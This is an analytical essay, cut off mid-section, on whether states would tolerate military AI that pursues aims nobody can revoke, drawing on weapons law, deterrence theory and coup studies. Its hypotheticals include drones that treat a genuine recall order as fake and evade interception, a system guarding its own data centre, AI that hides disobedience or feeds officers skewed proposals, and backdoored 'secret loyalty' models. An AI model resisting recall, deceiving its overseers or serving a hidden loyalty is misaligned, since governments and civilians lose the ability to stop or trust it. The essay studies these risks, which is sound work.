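# Would human-controlled states tolerate fully autonomous military AI?

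## What counts as fully autonomous military AI, and what would it mean to tolerate it?

Military artificial intelligence is software that does part of the work of fighting, such as recognising a tank in drone video, steering a missile after jamming cuts its radio link, or ranking an artillery battery's next targets. For decades, armed forces have had machines that fire on their own, mostly at incoming missiles. Cheap drones and better image recognition have since brought a similar ability to much smaller weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than ten years over what rules should apply to such weapons.

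Some writers on AI risk assume that states will eventually hand war over to machines, including machines whose aims have drifted away from anything a person ordered. Others reply that a human-controlled state would not tolerate such machines, and would refuse to field them, switch them off or destroy them. In this debate, a state is "human-controlled" if people, whether a cabinet, a dictator or a general staff, still make the decisions about war. Whether the reply is right depends a good deal on what "fully autonomous" means, because people use the phrase for very different systems.

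### Three kinds of autonomy

"Fully autonomous military AI" most often refers to an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still decides whether to activate it, where, and against what kinds of target. The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to defend against missiles. Once sailors put it in automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at anything that matches its threat profile. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from a Stockholm research institute, covers Phalanx, the Patriot missile defence system, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target. A 2021 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, traces the history from the air-defence computers of the 1950s to US weapons that automated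 every step of an engagement.

Weapons of this kind exist, but how far they have spread beyond air defence is less clear. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India (2026), found that operators steered the drone towards the station and that onboard software then chose what to strike, apparently the propane tanks. That finding comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic examiners who found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed.

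A much more ambitious system would run the operation as well as fire the weapon. Suppose a general gives it only a goal, to keep enemy drones off a city until the end of the month. The system decides where to put the radars, which interceptors to use and whether to hit launch sites across the border, and it revises these decisions as the enemy adapts. So far, armed forces have disclosed parts of such a system. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry announced tools in October that predict drone attacks and help to plan artillery operations. Israel says that its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, while officers approve the targets and commanders decide whether to strike. Both countries' tools are decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action, or help people to find them, and leave approval to a person. It may be a short step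 from these tools to a system that runs the operation, particularly where the approving officer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

The argument about toleration mainly concerns AI with its own military objectives, meaning a system that pursues military aims that no human set, or that no human can any longer change or revoke. No such system is known to exist, so this example is hypothetical. A navy orders a flotilla of undersea drones to close a strait. Its government then signs a ceasefire and transmits a recall order. The drones' software, which engineers trained to ignore fake enemy orders, classifies the recall as fake. The flotilla keeps sinking ships and shifts its patrols whenever the navy tries to intercept it. A person set that aim, but nobody can now revoke it. An aim that no human set could arise if training left a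 system with a goal other than the one its builders intended. A landmine also goes on killing after the peace, but it does not belong in this category because it has no aim to pursue and cannot change its methods when someone comes to clear it.

AI with its own military objectives can arise without anyone deciding to build it. A system that runs operations for a general becomes this kind of AI if its goal shifts as it learns, or if the means of changing its goal fails. The second problem is a form of loss of control, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it.

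### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers often sort weapons by a person's role in "the loop", the cycle that runs from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages a target only after someone approves. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones work this way, according to the defence ministry: the operator picks the incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the engagement itself. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while someone watches and can call it off, as when a sailor sits at the console of a Phalanx in automatic mode. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation, for instance because a loitering weapon has lost its radio link.

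Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories, and that actual control depends on design, deployment and whether an operator can step in before the weapon fires. A supervisor with two seconds to react is effectively out of the loop, even if the system is classed as on the loop.

For the question of toleration, a larger problem with this vocabulary is that it grades only the supervision of single shots. An officer could approve every strike a planning system proposes and still have lost any real say over the course of the war, because he sees only the options the system shows him. By contrast, a ship's gun that fires without anyone's approval doesn't threaten anyone's authority over the war. The terms "human control" and "command authority" fit the question better. Human control means that a person has enough understanding, time and means to direct a system and to stop it.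 Command authority is the recognised right and practical ability to order the use of force, redirect it or stop it.

### How the official definitions differ

The oldest definition in common use comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* quotes the 2012 version, which covers a weapon that, when activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision drops the word "human", but as Sari (2026) points out in a legal working paper, the directive defines an operator as a person anyway. A weapon that can pick and hit targets without further input still counts as autonomous if it has an override button. The directive classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it goes only after individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, as many homing missiles do.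 The wording may change again, because in June 2026 the President gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same test, defining autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. As the ICRC describes it, sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or movement, and software compares the reading with a stored target profile. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Because of that uncertainty, the ICRC wants to outlaw any autonomous weapon that a person's presence would trigger (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

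The newest definition comes from the Geneva expert group, which works under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the treaty's 128 parties agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026. The draft before them at the start of that session, which Just Security quotes, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined to technology that lets them find, choose and attack a target without input from their operator. States argued that week about the limits of the definition, and on the last day the Chair read his understanding of them into the record. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, so the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. On that reading,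 a drone that a pilot normally flies by hand would count if it also had a mode for finding and attacking targets alone.

The exception for a "specific group of targets" was a harder boundary to draw. If the people planning an attack have picked out a group, such as a particular formation of vehicles, a weapon that attacks only that group falls outside the characterisation. If they have named a class ("any tank in this valley") and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon falls inside. In a transcript from earlier in the week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate objected that the operator's original assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon travels. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have had to determine each one. The Zaporizhzhia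 drone shows how much a weapon's classification can depend on such phrases. If the target was the gas station, people chose it and the software only picked the spot to hit, but if the target was the propane tanks, the software chose them.

The three definitions differ, but all of them concern the choice of targets. They don't specify who sets the aims of a campaign or whether anyone can call it off. A machine that planned a whole war but needed a human to approve each shot would not be an autonomous weapon under any of them. Neither would an AI that developed its own war aims and pursued them by giving skewed proposals to the officers it served.

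In its rules for use, the December draft of the Geneva talks, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States were also to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in good time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the version adopted at the final session affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some language on missions remained on the last day, since Turkey stated for the record that it read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

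China went at the problem from the other side, by describing the weapon it would find unacceptable. Its working paper for the Geneva group in 2022 lists five features:

- lethality, in the sense of a sufficient lethal payload
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
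- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expected

In the same paper, an acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy as long as humans can suspend it at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the list allows almost every weapon a defence ministry would want to buy, including Phalanx and the Zaporizhzhia drone. But two of the features, evolution and impossibility of termination, are also marks of AI with its own military objectives, and China's is the only one of the four definitions to include them. Beijing has at least put in writing that no state should have a weapon that nobody can stop and that goes beyond its instructions, though this was easy to promise because nobody plans to build one.

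### What "tolerate" covers

To tolerate something is to know about it and allow it when you could stop it. A government is not tolerating a drift in its AI's aims if it hasn't noticed the drift, or if it has noticed but cannot stop the system. The result on the battlefield would be the same as if it had consented, so anyone who relies on states to prevent that result has to consider that they may not notice the drift or may be unable to stop the system, as well as that they may consent. The question of consent comes up at three separate moments.

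The earliest is the decision to field the system. At that stage a ministry is choosing a system to run operations towards a human goal, not one with its own military objectives, but it accepts some chance that the system will drift from that goal. Governments face a similar trade-off with predelegation, the practice of giving subordinates authority in advance to use a weapon, usually a nuclear one, under stated conditions. Predelegation allows a faster response but leaves less certainty about who will fire.

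Whether to keep the system running once its aims have diverged is a different decision, and probably a harder one. By then units and supply plans depend on it, perhaps in the middle of a war that it is winning. The divergence may also look small, as when the system holds back more interceptors than it should to guard its own data centre.

A state could strictly limit its own autonomous systems yet do nothing about those of other states, which it cannot switch off. It can respond to a rival's system by negotiating, threatening, sabotaging, attacking or building its own, but all of these risk inadvertent escalation, a widening of the conflict that no leader intended.

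### The claim in five premises

The claim that human-controlled states would not tolerate AI with its own military objectives is really a chain of five claims.

1. **They want control.** Leaders value command authority more than the extra fighting power that a machine outside their command might bring. This is compatible with a great deal of delegation, which means passing a decision to a subordinate or a machine within limits, and revocably unless stated otherwise.
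2. **They would notice its loss.** Economists call the one who assigns a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent, and the trouble between them is that the agent's aims or information may differ from the principal's. A government would have to spot the difference in an agent that works faster than its overseers and supplies much of what they know.
3. **They would accept the cost of acting.** Shutting the system down might leave a city without air defence for a week.
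4. **They would be able to act.** Someone must hold working means of stopping the system, and the people who receive the order must carry it out.
5. **Competition would not override the rest.** Fear that a rival will keep its own system running must not be enough to change the decision.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about 59 per cent of the time. But independence is a poor assumption. A government that cares intensely about command will fund monitoring and ways to shut the AI down, so the first premise makes the second and fourth more likely. Losing a war makes the argument less likely to hold, because it increases both the harm a shutdown would do and the pressure to compete.

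It also matters whether "states" means most states or all of them. A single government that let such a system run would disprove the claim that no state would tolerate one, and might endanger every other state.

The three decisions depend on the premises to different degrees. Refusing to field a system requires only foresight and enough resistance to competitive pressure, not an off switch. Shutting down one's own system after its aims have diverged depends on all five premises. To act against a rival's system, a government would have to detect the divergence despite the rival's secrecy, and acting could start a war.

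## Why would a state want its weapons to answer to human command?

The first of the five premises, that leaders value command more than extra fighting power, rests mostly on arguments older than AI. Writers on strategy, civil-military relations and the law of war have long explained why a government needs its forces to obey, and most of their reasons apply to machines as well as to generals. A few of these reasons support keeping a person close to the weapon, but most support only keeping a way to redirect or recall it.

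### Aims change while the war is going on

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, defined war as a continuation of politics by other means. Gideon Rose argues in *How Wars End* that officials therefore have to judge every act in a war by political as well as military criteria. For example, destroying a bridge may make tactical sense but still be bad policy if the government hopes to trade the land across the river for peace soon afterward.

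Rose writes that governments find this messy and are tempted to split the work, with politicians handing the war to the generals at the start and taking it back at the end. A Hoover Institution review of the book cites Tommy Franks, the general who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of the resulting disconnect between the fighting and its aftermath. Giving a campaign to an AI with a fixed goal would be a stricter version of the same split, because a general at least follows the news and can call the capital when the politics change.

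Splitting the work this way fails when the aims change, as they did in Korea. In June 1950 the United States intervened to push the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel, but by October it was trying to unify the peninsula. After China entered the war, the United States settled for an armistice close to the line where the fighting had begun. Moten's *War Termination* (2010), the proceedings of a West Point conference, opens with the remark that countries start a war for one purpose and end up fighting for entirely different ones. A system still pursuing the October aim a year later, however capably, would have been fighting for a goal its government had given up.

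Winning battles does little good without a political aim. According to an essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, US forces won the major battles in Vietnam, but the United States failed because its strategy consisted of tactical actions with no defined and feasible outcome. Without a political objective, the essay argues, a state cannot know when to end a conflict. This gives a government a strong reason to keep setting and revising the aims, but hardly any reason to approve each shot.

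### Threats and ceasefires need someone who can stop

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, distinguished taking something by force from coercing someone into handing it over. In the book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he pointed out that coercion requires more than a threat. The victim must also believe that he will escape the harm if he complies, because otherwise he has no reason to comply. A government that cannot restrain its own weapons cannot credibly promise to spare those who comply.

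The promise to stop matters most in what Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, called "compellence", which is making an enemy do something rather than deterring him from starting something. It often means hurting him until he gives way. Bombing gives the enemy no reason to give in if the attacker can't stop it when he does. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy sent the fleet to intercept ships, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its steamers whether to seek a collision. The confrontation could end peacefully only if Moscow could turn its ships and Washington could hold its fire.

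A state can sometimes strengthen deterrence by visibly giving up control. An automatic trip-wire may deter better than a leader who could lose his nerve. A state can also use one to threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, since the trip-wire never goes off if the threat works. Schelling thought that the American warnings against putting missiles in Cuba lacked the automatic quality that would have made them fully credible.

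Yet an enemy can avoid setting off a trip-wire by staying on his own side. A person chose where to put the wire, and it stays there. An AI with its own military objectives might attack an enemy who had stayed on his side. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike first. Automatic retaliation may help deterrence, but deterrence also requires retaliation to be predictable, and a weapon that sets its own aims would be less predictable than either a trip-wire or a president.

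Leaders have even used the prospect of losing command as leverage. Schelling quotes Shakespeare's Henry V, who tells the besieged town of Harfleur to surrender while his soldiers still obey him. The speech makes sense only because Henry can still offer mercy. If his soldiers had already stopped obeying him, the town would gain nothing by surrendering.

Human command also helps a state keep its promise of restraint credible after an accident. If a drone hits a convoy during a truce, the other side must guess whether a leader ordered the strike. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* predicts that AI will make such intentions harder to read. A government that can control its drones can at least ground the rest of them within the hour, which is better evidence of its intentions than an apology.

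Ending a whole war is harder than holding a truce. *Every War Must End*, a 1971 study by the American strategist Fred Iklé, examines why governments find it much easier to start wars than to finish them. According to a Jewish Policy Center review of the book, once fighting begins, forces other than a calculation of the best time to stop often drive it. The review's example is Japan in 1941, where leaders discussed when to strike Pearl Harbor but not whether to, though they could not picture how the war would end. Weapons that nobody could recall would also prolong a war, regardless of any effect of machine speed on escalation.

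Peace also depends on the enemy's command over his own forces. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling notes that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. A government that couldn't order its machines to stop would have much less to offer in ceasefire talks, and its enemy would have less reason to spare it.

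### An agent that nobody can punish

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, applied the principal-agent account to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). Civilian leaders are the principals, and officers, who know more about fighting, are their agents. In Feaver's terms, an officer "works" when he does what the civilians want and "shirks" when he follows his own preferences, however much effort that takes. The civilians decide how closely to monitor him, and he decides how far to comply based on his chance of getting caught and the punishment he would probably face.

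When the punishment for disobedience is heavy, fairly loose monitoring is enough to deter it. Suppose an officer values following his own plan at 5 and would lose 40 if his superiors dismissed him. A one-in-five chance of detection would keep him in line, because his expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is more than 5. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly pressed for a wider war than Truman wanted. MacArthur went, and his successor fought the limited war that Truman had chosen.

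If a machine replaces the officer, the 40 disappears. Schelling wrote that suffering requires a victim "that can feel pain or has something to lose", and that threats of pure damage do not work against an unmanned vehicle. Engineers can retrain or erase a system that disobeys, but only after the event and only if they still have access to it. An AI with aims of its own might have something to lose, since erasure would end its pursuit of them. Threatening such a system could make it obey or teach it to hide its disobedience.

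A machine is easier to monitor than a general in some ways, because engineers can log every sensor reading and run a thousand copies in simulation. But these advantages may not make up for the machine's speed or its overseers' reliance on it for information.

Tests are also a poor guide to war. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that the programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's targets and decoys would look like, and could not test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. He said military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and mentioned programmers whom the Navy flew out to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting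 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about software that followed hand-written rules. Systems that learn from data cope better with unfamiliar input, but his point about testing applies to them too.

Machines have some attractions as agents because they have no careers and no fear of death, and a leader who worries about a coup may trust them more than his own officers. But a government cannot punish a machine, so it has to rely on setting limits in advance and being able to stop it. These safeguards matter more with a machine than with a general like MacArthur, who had a reputation to protect and left when the president dismissed him.

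### Someone has to answer for it

Commanders answer for what their forces do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. Officers who could go to prison for an outcome will want to be able to influence it, so they have a personal reason to resist a weapon that nobody can direct.

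This incentive is probably weaker than it looks. The statute covers crimes that people commit, and a court could hardly convict a machine, so prosecutors would more likely examine the decision to deploy it. Because liability depends on effective control, an officer who had lost control might even have a defence. The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the statute, though each has its own military law.

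Automation may also make it harder to say who was responsible. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that when many people's judgments feed into one system, "everyone is responsible, and no one is". Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never vanishes, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a deployment. They are right in principle, but an officer weighing his own risk will care whether a prosecutor could identify him in that chain.

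### Would better AI make human judgment unnecessary?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a different reason for keeping people in charge. They argue that an army with AI fights better when people supply the judgment. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a tree is a tank. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to nearby civilians is acceptable to destroy the tank.

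If bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has done to prediction what a better oven does to bread. Armies will make far more predictions, and each one needs someone to decide what to do with it, so the value of human judgment goes up. They grant an important exception. If a commander can state precisely, in advance, what to do in each case, then one act of judgment can cover thousands of engagements and a machine can handle the rest. They sort military tasks accordingly:

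| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to specify** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

An intelligent enemy pushes tasks towards the bottom right of this table. If a force is very good at solving one problem, the enemy will change the problem, for example by poisoning the force's data or choosing unexpected aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay's later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), again concluded that greater military reliance on AI would make people more important in war.

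Lindsay argues in a 2023 article that good data and agreed judgments come from institutions, meaning the shared rules and procedures that make behaviour regular. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because maps follow a standard format and its databases hold records of past trips. War, however, tends to break out where shared rules are weak. Lindsay examines eight conditions under which machine learning does well, drawn from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that combat complicates all of them. One is that the task should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, he observes, it will undermine a condition for its own success. He expects automation to go furthest in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as supply and personnel.

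These arguments depend on viewing AI as a prediction machine. In 2023, Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction," a claim that was easier to defend before language models began drafting plans and comparing options. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as already moving "elements of judgment" deeper into military systems. Working out what a commander would want is also a kind of prediction. A model trained on a cabinet's past decisions and rules of engagement might guess its next choice better than a tired colonel could. Better prediction could then reduce the demand for human judgment, although Goldfarb and Lindsay expected it to increase that demand.

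During the Korean War, in the autumn of 1950, a very capable AI could have forecast what Truman would decide about crossing the 38th parallel. It might also have warned him that China would intervene, and saved a great many lives. But a forecast of his decision would not have committed the United States to anything. Allies and Congress had to deal with the decision because Truman was president, and a more intelligent adviser would not have had that office. MacArthur was able enough to plan the Inchon landing, which turned the war around that September, but Truman later dismissed him because he was pressing for a war the president didn't want.

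Better AI may therefore invalidate the argument that people make an army fight better, but a government would still have its reason to keep the power to overrule the AI. If human intervention usually made the fighting go worse, though, a government would lose battles by using that power, and might use it only when the aims of the war were at stake.

### Armies already delegate

A state can want command of its forces without wanting to watch every move. Under mission command, a commander sets out the purpose of an operation and the limits on it, and leaves subordinates to choose the means. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. Hepworth and colleagues count the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the countries whose armed forces profess it, and NATO has made it its overall philosophy of command, although practice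 varies a good deal. Australian doctrine describes using initiative as a duty, so a captain who loses radio contact should act on what his commander was trying to achieve rather than wait for orders.

Armies let a captain who is out of contact act without new orders because the enemy moves faster than reports can go up the chain of command and orders can come back down. Once contact returns, the commander can still change the objective or relieve the captain. A state that wants to keep command therefore has reason to prefer delegation it can revoke, even if very broad, to constant supervision.

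Shared training and mutual trust make it safer to delegate widely to people. In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker concluded that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and Hepworth and colleagues agree. A commander can have confidence in a machine, as an engineer does in a bridge, but the machine does not trust the commander.

Hepworth and colleagues want militaries to speak of "meaningful human command" instead of "meaningful human control". The newer term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the advance directives in which patients set out their medical wishes. Hepworth and colleagues object that "control" suggests an operator who watches the machine and can step in at any moment. That requires a dependable radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that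 made autonomy attractive. Under their proposal, a commander states the intent, the limits and when to report back. The machine then makes its own decisions within bounds that people have tested and certified, and it may break its mission into parts and assign them to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle can't get its message through and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he hears of it. They present this as the sort of initiative expected of a good human subordinate.

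That seems right for an ambulance, but the same rule would let a missile-armed system exceed a limit whenever it lost contact and judged that the mission required it. The undersea flotilla that mistook a genuine recall order for an enemy fake would arguably be acting on its commander's intent. A state that wanted revocable delegation would have to specify which limits the system may exceed for the sake of the mission and which it must obey even when it loses contact.

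There is also little evidence for the proposal. Bunker judged that four principles of mission command, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, applied to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", based largely on a story they wrote about a fictional vehicle. They acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not yet defined what a machine's understanding would be.

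Still, "command" is the more useful word here, since command is what a government would lose to an AI with its own military objectives. A little evidence also suggests that future officers care who gives the orders. A 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams directed by a machine.

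### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a state is deciding whether to give its border defences to an AI system that it could not recall once a war had begun. Let *v* be the gain in fighting power, *p* the chance that the system makes an unwanted attack, and *L* the loss from such an attack. Let *q* be the chance that the government will need to stop a war, and *S* the cost of being unable to. The state delegates if

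*v* > *pL* + *qS*.

With *v* = 10, *p* = 0.02, *L* = 300, *q* = 0.1 and *S* = 50, the expected loss is 6 + 5 = 11. That is more than the gain of 10, so the state keeps command. If better engineering halves *p* to 0.01, the expected loss falls to 3 + 5 = 8, below the gain, and the state delegates.

The decision changes at *p* = 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent, and no defence ministry could measure *p* that finely. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below that, it would need about 180 independent trial deployments, each as realistic as a war, with no unwanted attacks. Officials would have to guess, and those who wanted the system would tend to guess low. The formula also includes only losses to the state that decides. If half of *L* fell on a neighbour and the government ignored that half, it would delegate even at *p* = 0.02, since its total would be 3 + 5 = 8.

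If the state had a recall system that always worked, the loss of 5 from being unable to stop a war would disappear. At *p* = 0.02, the total loss from delegating would fall from 11 to 6, which is less than the 10 units of fighting power gained, so a state that would have refused the original system would have reason to accept this one. However, the recall system's radio link may give away a position or let an enemy send false orders. If these weaknesses take away less than 4 of the 10 units, delegating with a recall system is still better than keeping command.

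A larger *v* makes delegation more attractive but doesn't change the value of being able to recall the weapons. With *v* at 20, the state would delegate with or without recall, and being able to stop the war would still spare it a loss of 5. By this arithmetic, a state gives up recall only if keeping it reduces fighting power by more than 5, or if officials have persuaded themselves that they will never need to stop.

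## Whose command is it: the leader's, the officers' or the supplier's?

A government that can recall its weapons still has to decide who has the power to do so. The president, the generals and the company that wrote the software may all want that power, and each may have reasons to keep it from the others. When a ruler says that the state must command its weapons, he often means that he must command them personally. This complicates the premise that leaders value command, because a machine that reduces the army's control over its weapons may give the ruler more control over them.

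### Rulers who fear their own armies

Many rulers have had more to fear from their own officers than from any foreign army. Political scientists call rulers' precautions against this "coup-proofing". James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the regimes in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave sensitive posts to relatives and co-religionists, built a second army to balance the regular one, and had several security agencies spy on the soldiers and on each other.

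Coup-proofing weakens an army in battle. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge shows how Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training and kept decisions in Baghdad for much of the Iran-Iraq War. Parts of his army fought noticeably better late in the war, after he relaxed some of these practices. Coup-proofing can also provoke a coup attempt. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that rival security forces make a coup less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke officers into attempting one.

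A ruler in Saddam's position might see autonomous weapons as a way out of this bargain. Engineers can train a drone thoroughly without giving it a chance to conspire with a neighboring brigade. He might even accept machines that fight somewhat worse than soldiers, since he already accepts soldiers who fight worse than they could.

Machines that share software also tend to obey or disobey together. Suppose a ruler orders ten battalions to fire on a crowd, and each commander independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI model with the same 80 per cent chance of obeying run all ten battalions, the chance that all ten obey is about 80 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the ruler still needs ten people to obey.

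A usurper gains from shared software too. If the ten battalions have human commanders, he has to win them over one by one, and any of them might report him. If the battalions run on a shared model, he can take all ten at once by altering it or sending it orders that it accepts as genuine. A general with the codes, an engineer, a foreign intelligence service or the supplier might be able to do this. A ruler who likes machines because they cannot refuse him therefore has unusually good reason to fear that someone else could redirect them.

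### The Party and the gun

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The People's Liberation Army still answers to the Chinese Communist Party first, through a Central Military Commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and political commissars serve alongside its commanders. The Party doesn't seem to think doctrine alone secures loyalty. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission.

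In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led the army into the city, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

A party with that memory might well want weapons that could not refuse an order as Xu Qinxian did, but it would also worry about who wrote the software. Beijing already requires chatbots offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values", and it is unlikely to set a looser standard for the software in a missile battery. China's 2022 objection to weapons that nobody can stop fits this outlook, since it would not apply to a weapon that only the chairman of the commission could stop.

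### What goes when the soldiers go

Xu's refusal did not save the protesters. Refusal works as a check when many people refuse, or when a ruler expects them to and so never gives the order. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days of its start.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this check altogether. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but a leader who can replace them with machines no longer needs it. The report describes a head of state who makes the government's AI systems openly loyal to himself, a developer who plants a secret loyalty that later systems inherit as AI takes over AI development,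 and a small group with sole access to AI good enough at strategy or hacking to plan a coup. Automating part of the army could be enough, because some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other troops stayed in barracks.

The argument rests on history and reasoning rather than on any case of an AI-enabled coup. Hidden loyalties are at least technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Nobody has shown that a model with a hidden loyalty could pass a defence ministry's tests and then run a military operation.

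A secretly loyal system pursues an aim set by a person, unlike an AI with its own military objectives. The difference would matter little to the rest of the government, because either system would pursue something they had not ordered and ignore their orders to stop. Tests for either kind of system would help detect the other. But a ruler who wants personal control has reason to keep auditors out and give the stop codes to very few people. If he is dead, cut off or deceived by the system's reports, nobody else may be able to act. A ruler's insistence on personal command therefore supports the premise that leaders want control, but it also makes his government less likely to notice a loss of control or be able to respond.

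Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to build AI that obeys the law rather than a person and refuses to help with a coup. That would restore something like the check that officers provide when they refuse orders, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. But whoever trains the AI would decide which orders it refuses.

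### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fought Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, over almost exactly that power. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Most of what follows comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats nearly all of these facts as undisputed.

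Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two exclusions.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for different reasons. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes a February statement in which the company said that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to use in fully autonomous weapons. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans because it violates their fundamental rights. Better models could therefore remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the one to surveillance.

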